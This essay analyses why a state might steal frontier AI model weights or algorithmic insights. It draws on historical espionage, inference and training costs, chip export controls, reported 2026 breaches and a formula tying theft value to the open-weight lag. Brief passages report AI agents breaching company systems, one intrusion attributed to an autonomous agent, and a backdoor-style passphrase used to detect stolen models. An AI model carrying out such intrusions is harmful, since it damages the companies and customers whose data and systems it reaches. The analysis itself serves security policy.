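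Much of the difficulty with engines and other complex machines comes from tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down and often can't. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on it. If every designer retired without training a successor, they suggest, later designers would have to do something like inventing the weapons again, even with the old documents. The Independent's account of the argument adds that some laboratory procedures are so specific that even an experienced scientist needs personal instruction or a lot of trial and error. Former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and several co-authors, quoted in War on the Rocks, drew the military conclusion that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." On this view, a thief with a full set of drawings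 still lacks essential knowledge.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this problem has become much worse as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China had far better spies and communications but was still struggling to match American fighter aircraft. The paper concludes that imitating such weapons no longer saves time or money.

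*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) uses engines as an example. A 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. An imitator therefore has to find and remove even rare faults, and a stolen drawing doesn't show which faults its own factories will introduce.

Gilli and Gilli are right that drawings alone don't produce a modern fighter, but matching the best American aircraft is a very demanding test. A thief gains if it gets a better aircraft than it would otherwise have had, or the same one earlier, even if the original remains superior. China has also made progress since 2019, and its newer stealth fighters now fly with Chinese engines. This suggests that the obstacles were more a delay, perhaps a long one, than a permanent barrier, though it doesn't show how much espionage contributed.

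Lindsay (2015), in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*, makes a similar argument about stolen data in general. China steals a lot of it, but Lindsay considers China's ability to absorb it "questionable", especially for the most advanced products. In a shorter version for HuffPost, *Inflated Cybersecurity Threat Escalates US-China Mistrust*, Lindsay adds that China struggles to gain an advantage even from foreign data it obtained legally, so it can hardly be making good use of petabytes of stolen files.

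Other observers at about the same time thought China was absorbing foreign technology rather well. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to an American congressional commission in 2014, attributes China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some bought and some stolen. According to the testimony, manufacturing was no longer an obstacle. Both views hold that the value of a theft depends on the thief's own industry, but they disagree about how good Chinese industry was. Anything written in 2014 or 2015 is a poor guide to how good it is now.

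In a newer study, Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies, about 80% of them for China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40%. Companies where the attempted theft failed had no such fall, which makes it more likely that theft caused the losses. American exports in the affected industries also fell by about 40% over ten years.

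Kao and Tadepalli find no evidence that China increased its share of world exports in the victims' industries, and total world exports in those industries fell by 10%. Weak absorption of the stolen technology would explain this, but the thieves may instead have wanted it for weapons or for sales inside China. Cheaper copies could also have lowered the value of everyone's exports by pushing down prices. The export results are less certain than those for companies, because Chinese exports rose even in industries where the thefts had failed.

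### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the most famous success of technological espionage. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet leaders told their scientists to copy it, and the device they tested in August 1949 was a near replica. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which would mean espionage saved it roughly two or three years.

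The theft saved the Soviet Union little time for how complete it was, partly because a design was only part of what the country needed. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists the other requirements for a nuclear weapon, which include enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, physicists, chemists, materials specialists and an institution that can manage a huge construction project. Fuchs couldn't supply any of these. The Soviet Union was short of uranium at first, and it had to find ore and build a reactor before it could make plutonium for a bomb. Its physicists also repeated much of the American work, partly because their leaders feared that the intelligence was a trick.

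MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge explains some of the delay, but probably not most. The United States took about three years to build its first bombs, from 1942 to 1945, and the Soviet Union took four more years with the design in hand. Britain took about five, from 1947 to 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought their experience home. If tacit knowledge had been the main cause of delay, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union seems to have been faster because it put far more people and money into the project than Britain did.

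Soviet scientists had also been working on their own design, which they tested in 1951 and which was lighter and more powerful than the copy, so the theft did not leave them dependent on American designs. They were skilled enough to have built a bomb without stolen information, which limited how much time the theft could save, but the same skill let them use what Fuchs gave them almost at once.

The counterfactual value of the stolen design was that the Soviet Union had a bomb in 1949 instead of 1951 or 1952. The cost of a few spies was trivial next to that of the reactors. Stalin wanted to end the American monopoly as soon as possible, and gaining two or three years could have been extremely valuable to a government that feared an American attack.

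### Copies of IBM's computers

IBM announced its System/360 family of mainframe computers in 1964. At the end of the decade, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build their own compatible family instead of continuing with several incompatible Soviet designs. By 1970, East German engineers had already acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including an IBM 360. By 1973, the Dresden company Robotron was producing 80 to 100 computers a year.

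A large advantage of copying IBM's computers was that compatible machines could run the software IBM and its customers had already written. The Eastern bloc would have needed many years to replace that software. Macrakis counts the copying of the IBM 360 among East Germany's early successes.

The time saved is much harder to estimate than for the bomb, since nobody knows how well the abandoned Soviet designs would have done. The lag behind IBM is easier to see. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in the early 1970s, seven or eight years after IBM announced the originals. IBM brought out its next family, System/370, in 1970, and the bloc's copies followed in the late 1970s. So a decade of copying gave the bloc usable computers but left it about as far behind as before. The bloc could start copying a machine only after IBM had finished it, and meanwhile IBM was working on the next one.

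East Germany had less success copying memory chips than mainframes. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. By September 1988 the Stasi's sources had delivered a sample, information about manufacturing and the chip technology itself. The company showed the East German leadership a working chip that month, but it never managed to mass-produce it. Engineers who understood the design of a 1960s mainframe could build one from parts that a competent electronics industry already knew how to make, whereas a one-megabit chip required an extremely clean and precise production line, and the Western embargo covered much of the equipment.

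The historian Jonathan Zatlin is sceptical of the whole effort. In *Out of Sight*, he follows Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable technology spies, and argues that the Stasi was much better at observing things than at understanding what they meant. Ronneberger obtained banned chip samples from Toshiba and Intel, but the country still couldn't narrow the gap. This is compatible with the economists' finding that spying kept electronics from falling even further behind, since the history of a single spy wouldn't reveal that effect and a regression doesn't measure how much time the Stasi wasted.

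### When espionage has paid

In the successful cases, the state already had most of what it needed. Soviet physicists could check Fuchs's information and build on it, and East German engineers could make the parts of an IBM 360. Documents and samples helped much less when the missing piece was a production line, as with the megabit chip. A state therefore seems to gain most from theft when it is far enough behind that there is still much to steal, but not so far behind that it can't use what it gets.

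A state can also benefit from some stolen things without knowing how to make them. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China to the Byzantine Empire. The eggs hatched, the silkworms reproduced, and silk became one of the empire's most profitable goods. The empire still had to learn to make cloth from the silk, but it didn't need to know how silkworms produce it. American industrial spies in Britain around 1800 had a harder job because they had to find skilled workers as well as machines.

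Closed markets should make theft more valuable, because the thief can't buy the same thing. East Germany fits this description, but in the 2017 draft, stolen information helped about as much in sectors that could import fairly freely as in those that couldn't. Imported machines can make a stolen technique easier to use, which may have offset the effect of being able to buy the technology instead. The embargo probably also mattered because a country already under one has less trade to lose if its spies are caught.

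Finally, the value of stolen technology depends on what the state wants it for. Stalin needed a bomb that worked, and it made little difference that American scientists were already designing better ones. East Germany wanted to sell computers and chips in competition with companies that released a new generation every few years, so much of what its spies delivered was losing value before a factory could use it.

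## How model weights differ from other things spies take

Someone who steals model weights doesn't have to repeat the expensive part of production, which the developer has already paid for. Spies who stole designs still left their states with the product to make. East Germany obtained the technology of a one-megabit memory chip but couldn't mass-produce it, and Soviet physicists had a full description of the plutonium bomb but still had to build a reactor to make the plutonium. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper that argues for government approval of frontier models, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is roughly true for a thief who only wants to use the model and has the chips to run it. The weights are much less help in building the next model, which also requires chips.

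### Six properties compared

The entries in this table are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Captured factory | Weapon blueprint | Source code | Algorithmic insight | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One stage of production | The design only | Often a whole program | One ingredient | The whole trained model |
| Ease of copying | Impossible | Easy | Easy | Very easy, sometimes by word of mouth | Easy, but the files are large |
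| Dependence on people | High | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Equipment needed | Parts, materials and power | Factories and materials | Ordinary computers, or many chips for training code | Chips for training | Chips for inference |
| Loss of value | Years to decades | Years to decades | Months to years | Weeks to years | Months in business, slower for some other uses |
| Does the owner notice? | At once | Perhaps never | Perhaps never | Perhaps never | Better odds, but not certain |

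RAND's 2024 study says weights deserve special attention partly because they combine the results of the computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements that went into training (quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024). A weapon blueprint is less complete. It contains only the results of the design work, so the thief still has to pay for production. Similarly, a thief who steals training code still has to spend a great deal of money on chips to train the model.

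RAND added that a thief who has the weights can use the full model cheaply in "some (though not all) cases". But an AI product also includes separate software that lets the model search the web, run programs or keep working on a long task. A thief who took only the weights would have to write that software or adapt a free version.

Weights, like the Soviet bomb design, keep their value longer when the thief doesn't need the latest version.

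A company knows at once when an army occupies its factory, but it may not notice when someone copies a file, because the original stays in place. With model weights the owner has some chance of noticing, since a very large transfer is easier to spot than a photographed drawing. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee describes how a developer could also train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious model that appears in public. This would catch a thief who published the model or sold access to it, but not an intelligence service that kept it on its own machines.

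### Using a model and learning to build one

Stolen weights give a state one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model. But a state's ability to absorb what it steals matters about as much for insights as it did for the Stasi's documents.

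Much could be at stake because algorithms are improving quickly. The computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so the same chips achieved roughly three times as much each year. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, developers have also increased the computing power they use to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute, the computing power that older methods would have needed for the same result, about fifteenfold a year.

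A single stolen idea provides only a small part of that progress, and researchers publish many ideas anyway. The thief gains only the time until the idea becomes public or the thief's own engineers think of it, which can be weeks or years. Suppose a state plans to spend $2 billion on training during that time, and the idea cuts the computing power needed by 20%. The state saves $400 million or trains better models for the same money, while a state that trains no models saves nothing.

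Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show how far good methods can compensate for a shortage of chips. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek said the final training run cost $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Even a very efficient developer therefore needed a lot of equipment, and a thief who stole only DeepSeek's methods would have needed it too.

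### Why an idea can leak in a conversation

A model with two trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up two terabytes. Reading the weights aloud at one per second would take more than 60,000 years. A 200-word explanation of a training method takes up less than a billionth as much space, little more than a kilobyte, and an engineer can give it in under two minutes.

Size is a poor guide to value, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is among the most important ideas in the field. Yet participants in their workshop thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party.

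A company can keep its weights on a small number of guarded servers, but its insights end up on laptops, in messages and in people's memories because researchers use them in their work. The company may also reveal an idea by selling a product that uses it. For example, once customers could see that a model did better by working through a problem before answering, competitors knew the approach was worth trying.

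### What weights reveal about how a model was made

Banerjee argues in the same post, which he describes as hastily written, that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture "but not much else". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go slightly further, noting that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The two views are compatible. A skilled engineer can work out from the weights how many layers the network has and how computation is divided within it. But the weights contain no list of the training examples, no record of failed experiments and no explanation of how the developer kept tens of thousands of chips working together for months. A rival needs that information to train its own model.

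As an exception, Banerjee notes that a thief might learn trade secrets by asking the model about them if the developer trained it on internal documents. A commenter on the post doubted that current models' training data contains such secrets, but security specialists take the possibility seriously enough that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include control over the use of insights as training data at the second of their five security levels. Banerjee also points out that an attacker who gets far enough to copy the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets, so a state might rarely have to choose between the two. The distinction still matters for estimating V, the counterfactual value in the earlier formula, because the weights alone help a country catch up far less than the weights and secrets together.

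### Running a stolen model for a hundred people

Companies generally don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so the two-terabyte model is an assumption, though it fits RAND's description of frontier models as terabytes in size. The estimates that follow are rough and are meant to show the difference between a small group of users and a whole country.

The chips have to hold the weights in fast memory for the model to answer at a reasonable speed. Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so 15 chips would be just enough to hold the model. The machines also need memory for the text each user is working on. Three standard servers with eight chips each would provide 3.4 terabytes in total, which leaves reasonable room for that text. At about $40,000 each, the 24 chips would cost around $1 million. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so with cooling the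 three need roughly 40 kilowatts, about what 30 American homes use on average.

The 24 chips would probably be fast enough for a hundred people to use the model at once. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) reports that DeepSeek produced 168 billion tokens of output in a day on an average of about 227 eight-chip servers, or about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. A stolen frontier model would probably be larger than DeepSeek's, and small installations are less efficient, so a tenth of that rate seems a cautious assumption. The 24 chips would then produce about 2,600 tokens per second, or 26 for each of the hundred users. That is around 19 words per second, much faster than people read.

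The estimate is too low if each person directs ten AI agents that work all day without waiting for someone to read their output. Ten times as many chips would still cost only about $10 million, which most governments could afford if they wanted the model badly enough.

The state also needs people who can make the model run. Free software already handles most of this work for open-weight models, but a stolen model with an unpublished design would need new code written for it. A team of five to twenty good engineers could probably do this. That number is a guess, but it fits Nevo's view that the remaining work is small compared with producing the weights.

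### Running it for a national economy

Now suppose that 100 million people use the model and each needs 100,000 tokens a day, most of them intermediate work that nobody reads. The country would need 10 trillion tokens a day. At the same cautious rate, one chip produces about 9.3 million a day, so the country would need about 1.1 million chips. They would cost more than $40 billion and draw about 1.8 gigawatts with cooling, close to the output of two large nuclear reactors.

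If the model ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's, about 110,000 chips would be enough, and newer chips do considerably more than the H200. But demand peaks during working hours, and people who rely on agents might use far more than 100,000 tokens a day. A reasonable estimate could be anywhere from a hundred thousand chips to several million, and any number in that range is thousands of times more than an intelligence service needs.

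A shortage of engineers is less likely to be the bottleneck. Press reports put DeepSeek's staff at around 200 when millions of people were using its models. A national service would need many more people to build and maintain data centres, but a large country already has such workers.

Selling access abroad looks unpromising for the same reason. Banerjee argues that a state like Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it has too few chips and would operate at a smaller scale. He says a thief might do better with an unusually cost-effective model that the developer hadn't yet released, but he expects the developer would then release it and undercut the thief.

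A country needs chips to run stolen weights, but it could use the same chips to run its own model or a free one, so only part of their cost is a cost of the theft. The stolen weights are worth the improvement in each answer over those other models, multiplied by the number of answers. Across a whole country, even a small improvement could be worth a lot of money, but only if the country has the chips.

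### What chip controls prevent

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Renting was one way around the restrictions. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes how overseas data centres let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

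None of this would do much to stop a Chinese intelligence service from running a stolen model for a hundred analysts. China already has far more than 24 suitable chips, and a smuggler could bring in a few more. The service would hardly want to rent machines abroad anyway, because that would put a stolen secret on someone else's computer.

Running a stolen model as a national service leaves a state much more exposed to chip restrictions than running it on a few dozen chips. A million chips are much harder to smuggle, and a foreign data centre that rents out hundreds of thousands is hard to hide. The state can make its own chips, but it needs more of them if they are slower or use more power. Until it has enough, it has to take chips from other uses to run the stolen model.

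Chip controls can increase the incentive to steal in some ways, though. If chips are scarce, a model that gives equally good answers with half the computing power is worth as much as doubling the supply of chips for that work. An insight that lets models run on less computing power is valuable for the same reason. Controls also make it harder for a country to train a good model of its own, which is its best alternative to theft. So they probably reduce what a state could do with stolen weights across its economy, but make theft more attractive for uses that need few chips.

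### Known thefts of weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. A year later, this still seems true of finished frontier models, but at least one serious breach has reached unfinished ones.

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. It later said that the first affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that the data included unfinished model weights. These were probably versions of open-weight models that customers were adapting, rather than frontier models. Fireworks linked the first breach to a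 criminal group, and there is no public sign that a state was involved.

The criminals may not have wanted the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) connects the breaches to a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. Hijacking access makes sense for a gang without its own chips, because the victim pays for the inference as well as the model.

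Weights have also leaked through people who had legitimate access to them. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. In early 2024 Mistral AI said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither leak is known to have involved a state.

In July 2026, another intrusion reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts a huge collection of models for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Most of what the company hosts is free to copy, so a thief would have more to gain from its private data and credentials than from its public weights.

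### Insider cases and the October 2026 incidents

In the best-documented theft from a frontier developer, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). During that time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later told potential investors in his own company that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The pages were therefore more like the plans for a factory than a finished model, and Ding would still have needed chips, money and engineers to use them. American authorities arrested him in March 2024, which left his company little time to try.

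Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported in August that a federal judge had thrown out part of the jury's January verdict against Ding. The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage but upheld the conviction for trade-secret theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

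In October 2026 the United States nevertheless imposed sanctions on Ding's company, a Chinese investment firm and three related entities, and barred Americans from making significant investments in them. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On the present record, an employee stole for a private business that hoped to benefit from Chinese policy, so the case is weak evidence about what Chinese intelligence can do.

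In the OpenAI case, the engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room pleaded not guilty in November, according to the Chinese outlet Ifeng. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, a recording of a good technical discussion could be valuable even if the engineer never accessed the weights.

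In the Anthropic incident that month, a security start-up called Cathedral staged a demonstration in which its AI agents entered the company's business systems in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) that Cathedral claimed to have reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that weights, source code and conversations were not exposed. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security testing, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The breach is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal Claude, because business systems and the servers that hold the weights can have very different protection.

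### How much the absence of known thefts shows

A state that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep quiet, and the company might not know about the theft. Ding was arrested about 22 months after the first uploads. Fireworks initially found no sign that model data had leaked, then corrected this a month later. Companies that discover a theft may also prefer to tell only the government. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders and specialists in the field what would most improve AI security, and better sharing of information about incidents ranked second in importance. This suggests that even people in the industry don't hear about every incident.

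A small calculation shows how little the public silence should change one's mind about a quiet theft. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model for private use. If it had, there might be a 30% chance that the public would know by now. Seeing no report then reduces the probability only to about 15%:

0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

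If the thief published or openly sold what was stolen, the chance that the public would find out might be 90%, and the same calculation would give about 2%. These inputs are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The record is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and openly released or sold it, but poor evidence about what intelligence services have on their own servers.

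The record also doesn't show that the companies' security is good. States may have tried and failed, but they may also have made few serious attempts because they could download nearly as capable models for free.

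## Stealing a model compared with building one or waiting

Suppose Anthropic gave a foreign government a free copy of Claude Fable 5.2, with no conditions. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) rates it the best model available to the public on 3 December 2026. The government would take no risk and pay for no operation to steal the model, so the gift would be worth exactly V, the value the model adds beyond the best alternative.

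The government could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi scored 337 on the index Raschka used and Fable 5.2 scored 368, so getting Fable gives the government a 31-point advantage. That advantage probably won't last, because the best open-weight models have recently been about three months behind the best closed ones. Fable 5.2 came out in early November. If this pattern holds, an equally strong free model will arrive around early February, and the government will have had a somewhat better model for about two months.

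A government that can buy a subscription to Fable 5.2 does not get a better model by stealing its weights. It gains privacy and freedom from the company's restrictions, but an open-weight model also offers both.

Stealing a model saves a government the cost of training only if it was about to train a similar model itself. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo suggested that theft might put a state years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That could be true if the state's only other option is to build a model, but a state that can wait for a similar model to be released as a free download gains only months.

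### What building a model costs

Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it from the computing power used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that rate, the run would have taken about 350 million chip-hours and cost around $700 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. This estimate is rough, and the best models of late 2026 may well have cost more.

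Six months after Grok 4, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights. It scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch's index of general ability. Epoch estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $8 million by the same arithmetic, less than one-eightieth of the figure for Grok 4. Some of this difference probably reflects errors in the estimates, and Moonshot could learn from work that others had already done. Even so, the first builder's cost is a very poor guide to what a later builder has to pay for the same ability.

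Final training runs are only part of the cost of building a model. Epoch AI found that they accounted for less than half of research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, basic research and producing artificial training data.

Running an AI company costs far more than a single training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to training models and the rest to staff, serving customers and other expenses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount on computing and infrastructure alone in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI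 Chip Users explorer*. Much of that computing serves customers, so these totals overstate the cost of developing a model.

DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.6 million understates the cost of building a model like V3. The company multiplied the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's final training run by an assumed rent of $2 per hour, so the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, and most of the cost of owning the machines. The run used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at around $30,000 each. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the run with all the decisions already made, but a state starting from nothing would first have to learn which decisions to make.

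A state that insists on building a frontier model by itself must spend billions of dollars, and theft could save it much of that. But for most states the cheapest alternative is to wait, which costs no money but leaves them without a better model in the meantime.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

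Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for this work, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 171.

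The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. On 70 short tasks that each test a single skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. It did less well on simulated attacks with many steps. In a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

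### Why the measured gaps can mislead

Developers can tune their models, deliberately or by accident, to tests that anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The analysis is older and the gap may have narrowed since, but the difference between public and private tests is a good reason to suspect that headline figures understate how far behind open models are.

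Old tests can also hide a gap between models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* shows DeepSeek V3 nearly matching GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a set of tests suited to models of that time. But OpenAI had already released o1, which reasons at length before answering and scored almost 10 points higher than V3 on Epoch's index. A state could therefore get roughly GPT-4o's performance for free, but it was still well behind if it wanted the best model.

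The choice of index matters even among current ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), written when the model went on sale, reports that it scored 55 on another index from the firm that produced Raschka's. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Someone reading only that index would conclude that open-weight models had almost caught up.

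Open-weight models seem to lag behind closed ones on practical work. When Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, the closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with those.

Each score also has a margin of error that is large compared with the gap. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, 157 points, with a 90% interval from about 155 to 160. That five-point range equals more than four months of progress at the recent rate. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

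Finally, all these measurements describe how long past free equivalents took, but a thief wants to know how long the next one will take. The lag has varied a lot, from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, according to yaroslavvb's blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

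Three months is therefore a reasonable current estimate for general ability, but nine is possible for some kinds of work or if open developers fall behind again.

### Why a gap three times as long is worth nine times as much

Suppose the best free model improves at a steady rate of r points per year and will need g years to match the stolen model. On the day of the theft it is r × g points behind. After t years it has gained r × t points, so the thief's remaining advantage is:

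r × g − r × t = r(g − t)

The advantage reaches zero when t = g, because from then on the thief can switch to the free model.

To get the total, add up the advantage over the whole period. On a graph it forms a triangle with a height of r × g and a base of g, so its area is:

Total advantage = ½ × r × g²

The advantage is measured in point-years. One point-year is an advantage of one index point for a year, or of two points for six months. The gap is squared because a longer gap makes the thief's advantage both larger at the start and longer-lasting.

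Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. With a three-month gap, the thief starts 3.5 points ahead and gains 0.44 point-years in total. With a nine-month gap, it starts 10.5 points ahead and gains 3.9 point-years, nine times as much.

Suppose each point-year is worth $100 million to the state. The last column uses the odds and costs from the hypothetical theft described earlier: a 30% chance of success, a $10 million operation and an expected penalty of $20 million.

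| Gap | Lead at the start | Total advantage | V | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 0.44 point-years | $44 million | −$17 million |
| 6 months | 7 points | 1.75 point-years | $175 million | $23 million |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 3.9 point-years | $394 million | $88 million |

The theft breaks even at a gap of about four and a half months, but the exact threshold means little because the price per point-year is invented. Plausible estimates of the gap run from about three months to about nine. That range alone makes V uncertain by a factor of nine, and the state's intended use of the model adds more uncertainty.

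Delay hurts the thief most when the gap is short. If the thief gets the model working a month after its release, a three-month gap leaves two months of advantage and less than half of the original value, because (2 ÷ 3)² is 0.44. With a nine-month gap, the same delay reduces the value by only about a fifth.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation treats every point as equally valuable, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also assumes that free models improve smoothly, but they improve in jumps. In the extreme case, no better free model appears until one matches the stolen model. The thief then keeps its full lead for the whole period and gains r × g², twice as much as before. A nine-month gap would still be worth nine times as much as a three-month one.

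Epoch AI's figures don't fit a straight line very well. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag should mean a gap of just under 5 points, but it measured 8. If the lead starts at 8 points and shrinks steadily to zero over four months, the total is 1.3 point-years, compared with 0.8 from the formula.

The frontier has also moved about twice as fast as usual lately, with the best score rising from about 162 in June to 174 in November. Fable 5.2 set the November record, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend. A doubled pace doubles the value of a theft if free models stay three months behind, because three months of progress is then a bigger lead, but halves it if they stay the same number of points behind, because they catch up in half the time.

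The most important assumption is that someone will keep publishing good models. If open-weight developers stopped, freely available models would stop improving, and the thief would keep its full lead until it could build a model as good as the stolen one. The cost of building would then matter again, because building would be the only other way to get such a model.

### Where the formula breaks down

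#### Abilities with a threshold

Some uses need a certain level of ability and gain little from anything above it. If a free model already translates intercepted letters well enough, a slightly better one is worth almost nothing for that job. If only the stolen model is good enough, the thief gets the full benefit until a free model reaches that level. The total value is then the yearly benefit times the gap g, so tripling the gap triples the value.

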